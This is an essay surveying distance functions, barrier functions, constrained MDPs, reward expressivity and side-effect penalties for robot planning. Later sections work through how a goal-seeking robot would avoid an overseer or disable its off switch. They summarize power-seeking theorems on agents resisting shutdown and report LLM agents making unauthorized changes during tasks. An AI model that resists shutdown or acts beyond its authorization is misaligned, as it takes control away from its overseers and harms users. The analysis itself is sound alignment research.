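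*Mollified Value Learning* (Viswanath, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids calculating slopes, a step that can make training unstable. For each state, the method samples nearby points and penalizes the network if the value rises, on average, by more than the straight-line distance to them. In a small test with one square obstacle, it produced slopes similar to those of the Eikonal equation. Adding it to one existing method raised success from 46% to 77% in a large maze with a moving point. In a giant maze, however, the combination succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 73% when the existing method used an Eikonal constraint instead.

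Averaging over neighbours could cause errors at thin walls. In the U, a point 10 cm inside the back wall is about 10.6 m from the door on foot, while a point 10 cm outside it is only 3.4 m away. Because the two points are 20 cm apart, the method would heavily penalize a correct distance function for this pair. If enough of the sampled neighbours lie across the wall, the method pushes the network to underestimate how much the wall lengthens the route. Success rates in mazes don't measure this error directly.

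### Keeping avoidance separate

Control barrier functions take the opposite approach. The designers choose a function h that is zero or more wherever the robot is safe, such as its distance from the wall minus a margin of 0.3 m. A separate controller proposes a velocity towards the goal. A filter then selects the velocity closest to the proposal that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α · h,

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive constant. With α = 1, a robot 1 m outside the margin may approach it at up to 1 m per second, and a robot 10 cm outside it at up to 10 cm per second. The permitted speed falls to zero at the margin, so the robot never crosses it. This distance runs to the danger, whereas the strong thesis concerns the distance to the goal.

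Singletary and colleagues proved that designers can turn the repulsive part of a potential field into a barrier function:

h(x) = 1/(1 + U_push(x)) − δ,

with a small positive δ. The pull becomes the proposed velocity and the push becomes the condition. The same information about obstacles now affects the robot only when its proposed movement would be unsafe. In their example with two obstacles, the filter brought the robot to the goal without oscillations at every setting of α they tried.

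They also flew a small drone with each method. The potential field failed at a narrow doorway even after tuning, while the barrier function got the drone through without any. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot, however. When they gave a simulated robot inertia but kept a filter that did not account for it, the robot violated the safety margin at α = 2.

*A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Reciprocal Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2024) compared the two methods again and found a closer match. It treats the repulsive field as a type of barrier function that grows without limit at the obstacle, and the attractive field as a measure of progress for the main controller. Both methods can therefore use the same two functions, and they differ in whether they add them together or give one priority.

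Prioritizing avoidance doesn't give the robot a way round an obstacle. In the U, the filter would stop the robot 0.3 m from the back wall, closer than the potential field did. *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) compares standard barrier functions with a modified version at a concave obstacle. The robot gets trapped with the standard version, but the modified one adds movement along the obstacle's contour, which leads the robot out.

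A more exact distance to the obstacle doesn't necessarily help either. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) describes a new kind of stall caused by the interaction between a robot's shape and the way it can turn. The exact calculation exposed this stall, which the researchers had missed in earlier work because their approximation underestimated the effect of turning.

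### What moves into the function and what disappears

| Method | Where the obstacle enters | What happens in the U |
|---|---|---|
| Potential field | A push added to the height of nearby positions | The robot stops half a metre from the back wall |
| Navigation function | A factor in β, after someone deforms the map | The robot gets out from almost every start |
| Eikonal travel time | The speed permitted at each position | The robot leaves by the fastest route |
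| Barrier function | A separate condition on velocity | The robot stops at the margin unless a planner supplies a way round |

The function that represents the goal can also represent an obstacle's location and size, in place of a penalty. If the function is a travel time, it can also represent how strongly the robot should avoid the obstacle, because the designers choose how slow travel is in the area the obstacle covers. A navigation function can't represent this, since it equals 1 on every boundary. It would treat the pit and the vase alike, and a robot with no other way to the door couldn't choose to break the vase.

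A travel time doesn't show the reason for a delay, just as a single cost could reflect either a muddy floor or a broken vase. The ledge and 6 m of thick carpet both have a speed limit of 0.4 and take 15 seconds to cross, so an owner who later cares only about safety has to go back to the map to learn which of the two the robot may use.

A separate barrier also gives some protection from mistakes in the goal function. Suppose a learned distance wrongly shows a shortcut through a wall. A robot that follows the distance alone will drive into the wall, but one that also has a working barrier will stop at the margin. It will still fail to reach the door, and the barrier will protect it only from obstacles that its designers or sensors have included in h.

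## Whether a single number can express how much risk is acceptable

Walking around a wall adds a definite number of steps to a robot's route, but a 5% chance of never arriving has no natural length. A distance function that covers the ledge has to convert that chance into steps, and whoever picks the conversion decides how much risk the robot will take. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose from here on that the path past the vase is closed, which leaves the ledge (6 steps, 5% chance of falling) and the detour (12 steps, safe).

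### The exchange rate hidden in a distance

Without discounting, any chance of permanent failure makes a route infinitely long. The ledge is infinitely long whether the chance of a fall is 5% or one in a billion, so the robot would take the detour even if it were a million steps long. But a robot on a real floor also has some tiny chance of breaking down permanently. In a model that includes this chance, every route is infinitely long, as with climbing Everest, so the distance can't rank them.

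Discounting makes the price finite. If success is worth 1, a route of k steps with failure probability p is worth (1 − p) · γᵏ. A perfectly safe route has the same value if its length is

k + ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln(1/γ).

The second term expresses the risk as a number of steps. The distance that Myers and colleagues propose for worlds with random outcomes converts risk to steps at the same rate. It is the negative logarithm of the discounted probability of being at the goal, adjusted so that the goal is at distance zero from itself. If the robot can stay at the goal once it arrives, their distance for this route is the formula above in different units. Chances of survival multiply along a route, so their logarithms add up, as steps do.

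| Discount factor γ | Cost of a 5% risk, in steps | The ledge counts as | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | Ledge |
| 0.99 | 5.1 | 11.1 | Ledge |
| 0.995 | 10.2 | 16.2 | Detour |
| 0.999 | 51.3 | 57.3 | Detour |

A designer may raise γ from 0.99 to 0.995 only to give distant goals more weight, but the change also moves the robot's route off the ledge, because γ also sets how much risk the robot accepts.

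The length of a time step also matters. Suppose γ is 0.995 and engineers make the robot decide twice as often, so that the ledge takes 12 shorter steps and the detour takes 24. If they forget to adjust γ, the ledge counts as 22.2 steps and the robot goes back to using it, although nothing in the building has changed.

Designers can use a separate number to control how cautious the robot is. They remove the discount, end the trip when the robot falls, and add a penalty of F steps per fall. Ignoring the few steps that a fall cuts short, the ledge then counts as 6 + 0.05F steps, which is more than 12 once F exceeds 120. But F still trades falls against steps, so the robot would go back to the ledge if the detour were long enough.

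### A limit instead of a price

The owner might prefer to set a limit, such as a fall on at most 2% of trips. This can be expressed with a *constrained Markov decision process*, an ordinary decision process with several running totals, in which the agent optimizes one total while keeping the average of each of the others within a limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard theory, and Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains its main results.

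Let q be the share of trips on which the robot takes the ledge. The chance of a fall is 0.05q, so the limit allows q to be at most 0.4. The average planned length, which counts the ledge as 6 steps whether or not the robot falls, is 6q + 12(1 − q) = 12 − 6q. This decreases as q increases, so the best policy takes the ledge on a random 40% of trips, for an average of 9.6 steps. Altman proved that agents in such problems can always achieve the best result by choosing actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

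The usual way to find such a policy is to put a price λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, on exceeding the limit. The robot then minimizes

12 − 6q + λ · (0.05q − 0.02).

The robot always takes the ledge if λ is below 120 and always takes the detour if λ is above 120. At exactly 120, the total is 9.6 for every q. This is the right average length, but it doesn't identify the right policy, because always taking the ledge and falling 5% of the time scores the same as the 40% mixture.

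Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob chooses at random, every strategy gives her the same expected winnings, but only choosing at random protects her if Bob changes his strategy.

No distance function can single out the mixture either, because the robot always takes the shorter route if the lengths differ, and if they are equal, every mixture of the two routes ties as well.

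*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a monitoring task, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a place between them. With fixed weights on the regions, the agent either stays in one region forever or leaves each region as soon as it can, unless the weights make all policies tie. The paper instead lets the weights change while the agent is running and treats them as part of its state. A weight rises while the agent is behind on a requirement and falls while it is ahead.

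The same method works for the robot, provided that someone retrieves it from the pit after each fall. Suppose the penalty for a fall rises by 3 after every trip along the ledge and drops by 2 after every detour. These changes are proportional to how far each route's risk is from the limit, which is 3 percentage points above it for the ledge and 2 below it for the detour. The robot takes the ledge whenever the penalty is below 120. Starting from 119, the penalty goes to 122, 120, 118, 121 and back to 119, so the robot takes the ledge on two trips in every five. It doesn't need to choose at random, because the penalty depends on its earlier choices.

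### How much the coin toss matters

An average limit makes sense for a company with a thousand robots, but less sense for a single trip. If the coin toss selects the ledge, the robot takes a route with a 5% chance of a fall; the 2% was its chance before the toss. Szepesvári also notes that random choices are hard to defend in applications such as self-driving cars, because people want to know who is accountable and why the system acted as it did.

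If the owner forbids coin tosses, the robot takes the detour every time, as it would with any penalty above 120. The owner loses 2.4 steps per trip on average. That loss is small, but Szepesvári gives a two-state example in which the loss from the ban can be as large as the difference between the best and worst policies.

But forbidding coin tosses doesn't make a penalty equivalent to a limit. Suppose the builders add a bridge that takes 11 steps and has a 1.5% chance of a fall.

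| Route | Steps | Chance of a fall | Total, penalty 50 | Total, penalty 120 | Total, penalty 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 6 | 5% | 8.5 | 12 | 16 |
| Bridge | 11 | 1.5% | 11.75 | 12.8 | 14 |
| Detour | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The bridge is the shortest route within the 2% limit, but no penalty for falling makes it the best choice. The ledge is best at any penalty below 120, and the detour is best at any penalty above it. No discount factor makes the bridge the best choice either. This seems a more serious problem than the missing coin toss, because an owner who says "at most 2%" would probably expect the robot to use the bridge.

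With so few routes, designers could work out the total risk of each one, delete those above 2%, and measure distance over the rest. This is much harder in a large building, because a route can exceed the limit through several small risks that are each acceptable alone. Szepesvári recounts a proof that even checking whether any policy without random choices meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. If random choices are allowed, the constrained problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

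### What rewards cannot express

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. If this were true without qualification, any limit on risk could be expressed as a reward. Several teams have looked for goals that no reward can express, mostly considering *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state). A penalty added to step costs is a reward of this kind.

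*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In a version of one of their examples, the robot has to pass two pillars, and people in the building don't mind which side it uses as long as it uses the same side both times. The paths meet again between the pillars, so the robot's position there is the same whichever side it took. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, then both sides must be optimal at each pillar, which makes left-right and right-left optimal too. Therefore, no reward makes only the two acceptable policies optimal.

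Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. But they also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. They applied it to a grid with a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. With the resulting reward, the agent learned to be very cautious, and next to the fire it chose only moves that couldn't take it into the flames. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire produced a slightly different policy. Rewards can therefore express a good deal of caution if the designer knows exactly which behaviour they want.

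Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They prove that a reward can do this for a combination of several objectives only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. So no reward can express "maximize one thing while keeping another above a threshold", except in trivial cases. In the ledge example, a policy should get better as q rises to 0.4 and then worse as it breaks the limit, but the expected reward is linear in q, so it can't rise and then fall.

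Skalse and Abate also consider an agent that prefers a guaranteed 5 points to a 50% chance of 11. People often model this caution by applying a curved function to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. They prove that no other Markov reward can reproduce these curved totals for every possible sequence of states and actions, at least when γ is 0.5 or more. Such a reward can exist in a tree-shaped world, where each state can be reached in only one way and so identifies everything that came before it.

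Their third class consists of *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any particular building, some reward ranks policies correctly, but no single reward does so for all buildings unless the task is trivial. This result partly favours distances, because designers can compute the distance back to the start from the model of each building, and it becomes infinite wherever the robot is no longer guaranteed to be able to return. Designers still have to specify this distance separately, since the distance to the door doesn't include it.

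These theorems may seem more damaging to penalties than they are. Skalse and Abate point out that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. Designers could make the robot use the bridge, for instance, by adding a penalty of 10 for stepping onto the ledge. But they would already need to know that the robot should use the bridge, which is what they wanted the planner to work out. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank policies correctly because learning agents seldom find the best one, so the reward must also determine which of two imperfect policies is better.

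Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, responded to Abel and colleagues by identifying exactly what conditions preferences must satisfy for a Markov reward to exist, with a discount that may vary between transitions. The conditions are the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how preferences carry over from one moment to the next. Limits on averages violate two of the standard axioms. One of these, independence, requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third option.

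The robot's 40% mixture breaks this rule. The owner prefers the detour to the ledge, because the ledge exceeds the limit. If each option is given a 40% chance, with the detour taken the other 60% of the time, the first mixture is still just the detour, at 12 steps. The second uses the ledge 40% of the time, which meets the limit and averages 9.6 steps, so the owner now prefers the option that includes the ledge.

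One can conclude from this that wanting an average limit is incoherent, and that a rational owner would set a penalty for falls and accept the result. I find this fairly persuasive for a single owner who bears all the consequences. It is less persuasive when the limit comes from a regulator or a contract, because the owner must then meet it whether or not it matches anyone's utility function. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that a class of problems that includes constrained ones cannot be formulated using rewards that stay the same over time. The robot's penalty for falls is not such a reward, because it changes.

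### Danger that depends on what came before

Some dangers depend on the past. Suppose the robot's motor burns out if the robot climbs a ramp three times without resting. If the state records only position, it is the same on the third climb as on the first, just as it is the same whether a vase is whole or broken.

The standard remedy is to enlarge the state. If the state also records the number of climbs since the last rest, the third climb leads to a "burnt out" state, which is an ordinary dead end. The distance then works again, but a building with 1,000 squares now needs 4,000 states if the count runs from 0 to 3. Bowling and colleagues mention the same remedy for an agent that dislikes variable rewards. Such an agent might receive 0 or 1 by chance and then get to choose between 0 and 1. If its dislike is strong enough, it chooses whichever it didn't get before, which requires remembering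 what it got.

Several methods track the total cost and change the reward when it exceeds a budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget, to meet the limit on practically every run. The paper's own method keeps the added reward bounded. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses a milder scheme that penalizes the agent for its whole accumulated cost when it exceeds the budget. This makes the penalty proportional to the harm, but it also creates a sudden jump in the reward that a neural network must learn to approximate.

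*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) combines penalties with an enlarged state. On several benchmarks, it reports better rewards, better enforcement of the limits, or both, compared with leading constrained methods. This suggests that penalties seem weak partly because they are applied to states that leave out relevant information.

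A running total of past harm works well for heat or wear, which build up visibly, but not for the pit, because the total stays at zero until the robot falls. For rare disasters, the state has to include the risk that the robot has *planned* to take. Suppose the robot starts each trip with a risk allowance of 2 percentage points, and every risky passage uses some of it up. It can then cross the bridge but not the ledge, and after crossing the bridge it could not cross a second one with the same risk. Minimizing distance over these enlarged states selects the bridge, which no penalty for falling could do. A single number per state is enough here because the designers have put the owner's limit into the states.

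### A penalty just large enough to be safe

Other researchers accept that agents trade penalties off against reward, and try to calculate a penalty large enough to keep the agent safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) does this for deterministic worlds, much as Massiani and colleagues did for viable states. In such a world every action is either safe or certain to lead to failure, so the question of acceptable risk doesn't arise.

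Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. They want the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent minimize its probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. They consider tasks without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. Unless the ordinary rewards already include something worse, their penalty has the size

(R_max − R_min) · D / C.

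R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. D is the longest expected time to finish from any state under any deterministic policy that is sure to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of policies has a starting state where their chances of a safe finish differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

Suppose a robot chooses once between the ledge and the detour. Each step has a reward of −1 and the end of the trip has a reward of 0, so R_max − R_min is 1. With D = 12 and C = 0.05, the penalty is 1 × 12 / 0.05 = 240. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any larger penalty makes the optimal policy safe, and a robot with such a penalty does take the detour.

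They also state that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, but in the example a penalty of 200 makes the ledge cost about 16, so the robot already takes the detour. The formula is better understood as a safe upper estimate. It also fails if the builders reopen the path past the vase. Two routes are then equally safe, so C is zero and the formula gives no finite penalty, even though a penalty of about 45 would keep the robot off the ledge.

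Agents can't easily measure C or D, so the team's learning method estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has seen so far. They tested it in a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's chosen one 25% of the time. Small fixed penalties left the agent unsafe and large ones slowed its learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they made random actions more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty.

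Their main test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. They compared their learned penalty with an ordinary learning algorithm and two constrained ones whose cost limits were set to zero. Over ten runs, all three alternatives earned high rewards but kept colliding. The robot with the learned penalty collided far less often and still learned the task, though it earned somewhat less reward.

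This is good evidence that a penalty can beat constrained training in practice. It is stronger evidence against two particular algorithms than against limits themselves, since a policy that really met a limit of zero would never collide.

The method always minimizes risk, so it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. If a 1,000-step route were slightly safer than the detour, the robot would have to take it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse and that the theory treats every unsafe ending as equally bad. They note that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby and suggest scaling the penalty to the harm, which would require someone to choose the scale.

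### Training with penalties and with limits

More recent work mostly favours limits, largely because good penalties are hard to find. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists the difficulty of tuning the penalty as a drawback of the simplest methods. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot controllers that take images and language as input. It argues that a fixed penalty can still favour a high-reward run that exceeds the cost budget. It keeps reward and cost separate and combines them with a Lagrange multiplier.

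The form of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* (2026) considers penalties on the amount by which a policy's average cost exceeds its limit. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 200 steps times the excess risk over 2%, and nothing if the robot stays within the limit. The total is then 6 + 200 × 0.03 = 12 steps for always taking the ledge, 12 for always taking the detour, and 9.6 for the 40% mixture. This penalty selects the right policy, as would any rate above 120. If the designers square the excess instead, the robot always exceeds the limit slightly. A rate of 6,000 leaves it with a 3% risk, and a rate of 60,000 reduces the risk to 2.1%. *CSPO* warns that such large coefficients can make training noisy and agents too cautious.

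The penalty on the excess applies to the whole policy's average, so designers can't assign it to a particular state or include it in the length of a step. It therefore doesn't help them replace limits with a distance over the original states. They also have to know that the penalty rate must exceed 120, the Lagrange multiplier from the constrained problem. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes finding a usable lower bound of this kind as a significant unsolved difficulty.

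*Position* (2025) argues that engineers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, but it also gives reasons to keep them. Fixed penalties fit into existing training programs and often work adequately, while constrained training can oscillate or diverge. A model that meets a limit on its training data may also break it on new data, though penalties don't solve this problem either.

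*FAITH* (2026) makes a criticism that applies to both approaches. Reward and safety compete while the agent learns its task, and an update that improves one can undo progress on the other, whether the designers use a fixed penalty, an adjustable multiplier or alternating updates. The alternative is to enforce safety on the action the robot is about to execute, as barrier functions do. With such a filter, the robot can learn its route without a penalty for falling, but someone still has to decide whether a 1.5% chance of a fall is low enough to let the robot onto the bridge.

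## Harm that does not stand between the agent and its goal

When the path past the vase is open again, a robot that plans with the undiscounted distance takes it, because that path is 8 steps long, the detour is 12, and breaking the vase adds no steps. A more accurate distance makes the problem worse. A robot with a crude distance might overestimate the path past the vase at 13 steps and take the detour by luck, but once its designers correct the error, it breaks the vase on every trip.

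One reply is that the owner gave the robot the wrong goal. If the goal is "at the door, with the vase intact", every state with a broken vase is a dead end, and the exact distance leads the robot along the detour. This works, but the owner has to list the vase, the rug, the cat and everything else in the building worth keeping, which moves the list of hazards into the goal.

Such goals are likely to be incomplete. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out that engineers used to write a planner's model and its goals together, so they knew everything the model contained. A model learned from data may include many facts its user has never looked at. Untrained users may also expect the planner to fill the gaps in a goal with common sense, as another person would.

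Language model agents that do office work already cause harm of this kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 tasks and counted changes that the user hadn't authorized. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so an agent's success is weak evidence that it did no damage. Ambiguous instructions carried the highest risk, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks that contained traps. These agents don't plan with an exact distance, so we can't infer from these figures what such a distance would do.

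### Being switched off is a dead end too

A distance can also record dangers that the designers don't want the robot to avoid. A robot switched off for good never reaches the door, so being off is infinitely far from the goal, just like being in the pit. Suppose an overseer in a corridor permanently stops one passing robot in ten. With γ = 0.99, this risk adds 10.5 steps to the distance under the formula that converts risk into steps, so the robot will walk up to 10 extra steps to avoid the overseer. If it could disable its off switch in one step, it would do that instead.

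Making the robot more careful about the pit also makes it more careful about the overseer. With γ = 0.995 and the path past the vase closed, the ledge counts as 16.2 steps, so the robot takes the 12-step detour. If the overseer stands on the detour, that route counts as 33 steps and the robot takes the ledge instead. It prefers a 5% chance of falling into the pit to a 10% chance of being stopped by the overseer, because both count only as failures to arrive when the distance is computed.

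Temporary stops have a much smaller effect. If the overseer pauses one robot in ten for 5 steps, the corridor takes about half a step longer to cross on average.

If designers stopped counting steps once the robot was off, shutdown would become attractive, as the pit did when a fall ended the episode. To make the robot indifferent between shutting down and continuing, they would have to add by hand, at every state, a shutdown penalty equal to the remaining distance to the goal.

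All this assumes that the designers know the agent's goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what happens when the designers know only how the agent behaved in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a random one of the many reward functions that would make that behaviour optimal. The agent then meets a new situation in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it has never seen, whose rewards training did not constrain.

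The proof works by swapping the rewards of two states. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose that shutting down is the best action under some reward function. If γ is high enough that repeated visits to one of these other states count for more than a single visit, the shutdown state must have a larger reward than that state. Swapping the two rewards gives the larger one to the state that the agent can keep revisiting, so the agent now does better by staying on. The swap changes no reward that the agent received in training, so the new reward function fits the training as well as the old one.

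If the agent can revisit n states in this way, every reward function that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on, and no two functions share a counterpart. At least n/(n + 1) of the functions therefore favour staying on, which is 90% when n is 9.

The theorem assumes that:

- the agent learns a goal in training, and every goal that fits the training is equally likely;
- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
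- no reward is negative;
- γ is high;
- the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

Banning negative rewards rules out step costs, but a robot still avoids shutdown if its distance to the goal keeps counting after it is shut down. The theorem extends this worry to agents whose goals nobody chose.

Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to real systems, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what they imply about the danger from AI. An obvious weak point is the assumption that the agent's goal is chosen at random. In Krakovna and Kramar's own example, the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Almost none of the reward functions that fit the training would have produced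 this behavior, since they could reward anything in the new levels. Training seems to have given the agent a habit closely related to what had earned it rewards.

The theorem can be defended without predicting where the agent will run, because an agent that wants to reach the end of the level also has to stay on, as do agents with most other goals. This defence seems right, but it rests on plausibility and no longer supports the figure of n/(n + 1).

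### Keeping many states within reach

The most promising repair is to measure distance to many goals instead of one. A robot that must keep every state reachable would have a reason not to break the vase, because afterward it could not reach any state in which the vase is intact.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this idea into a formula. Let R(x; y) be the best expected value of γ to the power N, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If the trip certainly takes k steps, R is γᵏ, so it is the goal distance in another form, calculated for every pair of states. With γ = 1, it is simply the best chance of ever getting from x to y. The relative reachability penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

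D(s; b) = the average, over all states x, of max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

The quantity D measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each state. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β · D, where β is a number the designers choose.

In the building with 1,000 squares and one vase, without the pit and with γ = 1 in the formula for R, the robot can reach all 2,000 states before it breaks the vase. Afterwards it can reach only the 1,000 in which the vase is broken, so D is 0.5. If D is counted once, the total for the path past the vase is 8 + 0.5β, and the robot takes the detour when β is above 8.

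The distance is now the penalty rather than a replacement for it. This helps the designers, who no longer have to mention vases, but they still have to choose β.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. Relative reachability does this, but when all states are weighted equally, each additional broken vase adds a smaller penalty. Each one halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty is 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth, which gives a robot that has already broken nine almost no reason to spare the tenth.

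### What to compare the world with

The penalty also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

- the *starting state*, as the world was when the agent began;
- *inaction*, as the world would be if the agent had done nothing since the start;
- *stepwise inaction*, as the world would be if the agent had done nothing on its last step only.

The tests used three small grid worlds. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal with or without taking the dish away. In the second, a vase will fall off the end of the belt unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward. In the third, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99 in the formula for R.

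| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the food away | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Vase on a belt | Saves it | Saves it, then puts it back | Saves it |
| Box | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner |

When the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent prevents it. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the vase broke, so the agent collects its reward for saving the vase and then puts it back on the belt to match that world. Stepwise inaction avoids both mistakes because it penalizes the agent for each action only once, when it acts.

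An older measure, which penalized the agent only for being unable to return to the baseline state, failed the box test with every baseline. The agent can push the box to the side and later push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can never restore the exact original state. It therefore gets the full penalty wherever it pushes the box and has no incentive to avoid the corner.

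Stepwise inaction needs a correction for delayed effects. If the robot places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole on the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing from then on, one with its last action and one without it, and compare them.

Even with this baseline, too much harm can go unpenalized. In their example, an agent is driving with coffee on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Since the crash would spill the coffee anyway, the agent is not penalized for spilling it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. With such a baseline, the agent could be compared with a competent driver instead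 of a crash, but the designers would need a model of what the driver would do.

These tests were good at isolating mistakes, but the way β was chosen helped the penalties. For each penalty and each grid world, the team tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Designers who need a general penalty because they can't write down their preferences can't choose β that way.

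### When gaining options is the danger

Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with a set of extra reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the agent's task. If V_r(s) is the most reward of kind r that the agent could collect from state s, the penalty is

the average, over all r in the set, of | V_r(b) − V_r(s) |.

With one reward function for each state, this is close to relative reachability. The main difference is the absolute value, which penalizes gains as well as losses.

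Suppose the set has four reward functions, which reward standing at the door, standing in the cupboard, having an intact vase and having a broken vase. Each is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve what the function rewards, and 0 if it can't or is switched off. The baseline is doing nothing.

| Action | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for losses and gains |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the vase | 0.25 | 0.25 |
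| Catching the vase as it falls | 0 | 0.25 |
| Disabling the off switch just before a shutdown | 0 | 1 |

Relative reachability counts only losses, so it doesn't penalize the robot for disabling the switch. If the robot did nothing, it would be off and unable to reach anything, so staying on can only add to its options. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their off switch to reach a goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone. The pattern didn't hold in another grid world, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

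Counting gains also causes a problem, as the second row shows. A symmetric distance between states penalizes an agent as much for saving a vase as for breaking one, which TurnTrout lists among the faults of measuring impact this way. Any β small enough to let the robot catch the vase for a given reward also lets it break the vase for the same reward. A distance that depends on direction solves this problem but brings back the one with the switch. The designers want to encourage one gain and forbid the other, but neither version of the formula distinguishes between them.

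Later methods have mostly changed other parts of the design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with several value functions that the agent generates itself. It penalizes only negative changes, so its agents may be as free to disable a switch as those in Krakovna and colleagues' test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lets designers use any scoring function in place of the agent's own values. It also adjusts the penalty weight, β, while the agent is running, with a guarantee on how often violations occur. This removes much of the guesswork in setting β, but somebody still has to decide how many violations are acceptable.

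### Other people's goals

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes attainable utility preservation and a related method based on future tasks for protecting what the *agent* can do. It adds that both methods provide this protection through an extra reward.

An agent's own options can be a poor guide to the options other people have. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still take the object down, so it has lost no options, but shorter people can no longer reach it.

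They instead ask what others will be able to do after the agent has finished. A plan has a *goal side effect* on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. The designers list pairs of goals and agents, give each pair a weight, and score a plan by adding up the weights of the pairs whose goals it puts out of reach. The planner looks for the lowest-scoring plan that achieves the agent's own goal. In terms of distance, it tries not to make anyone else's goal infinitely far away.

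The main example is a robot truck that has to drive to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither can cross the oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. If it drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three of the animals' goals, but if it cleans the right squares, it blocks only one.

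Klassen and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that minimizes the number of facts a plan changes.

| Method | Facts changed | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 17 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Change as few facts as possible | 13 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Block as few goals as possible | – | 1 | 38.0 s |

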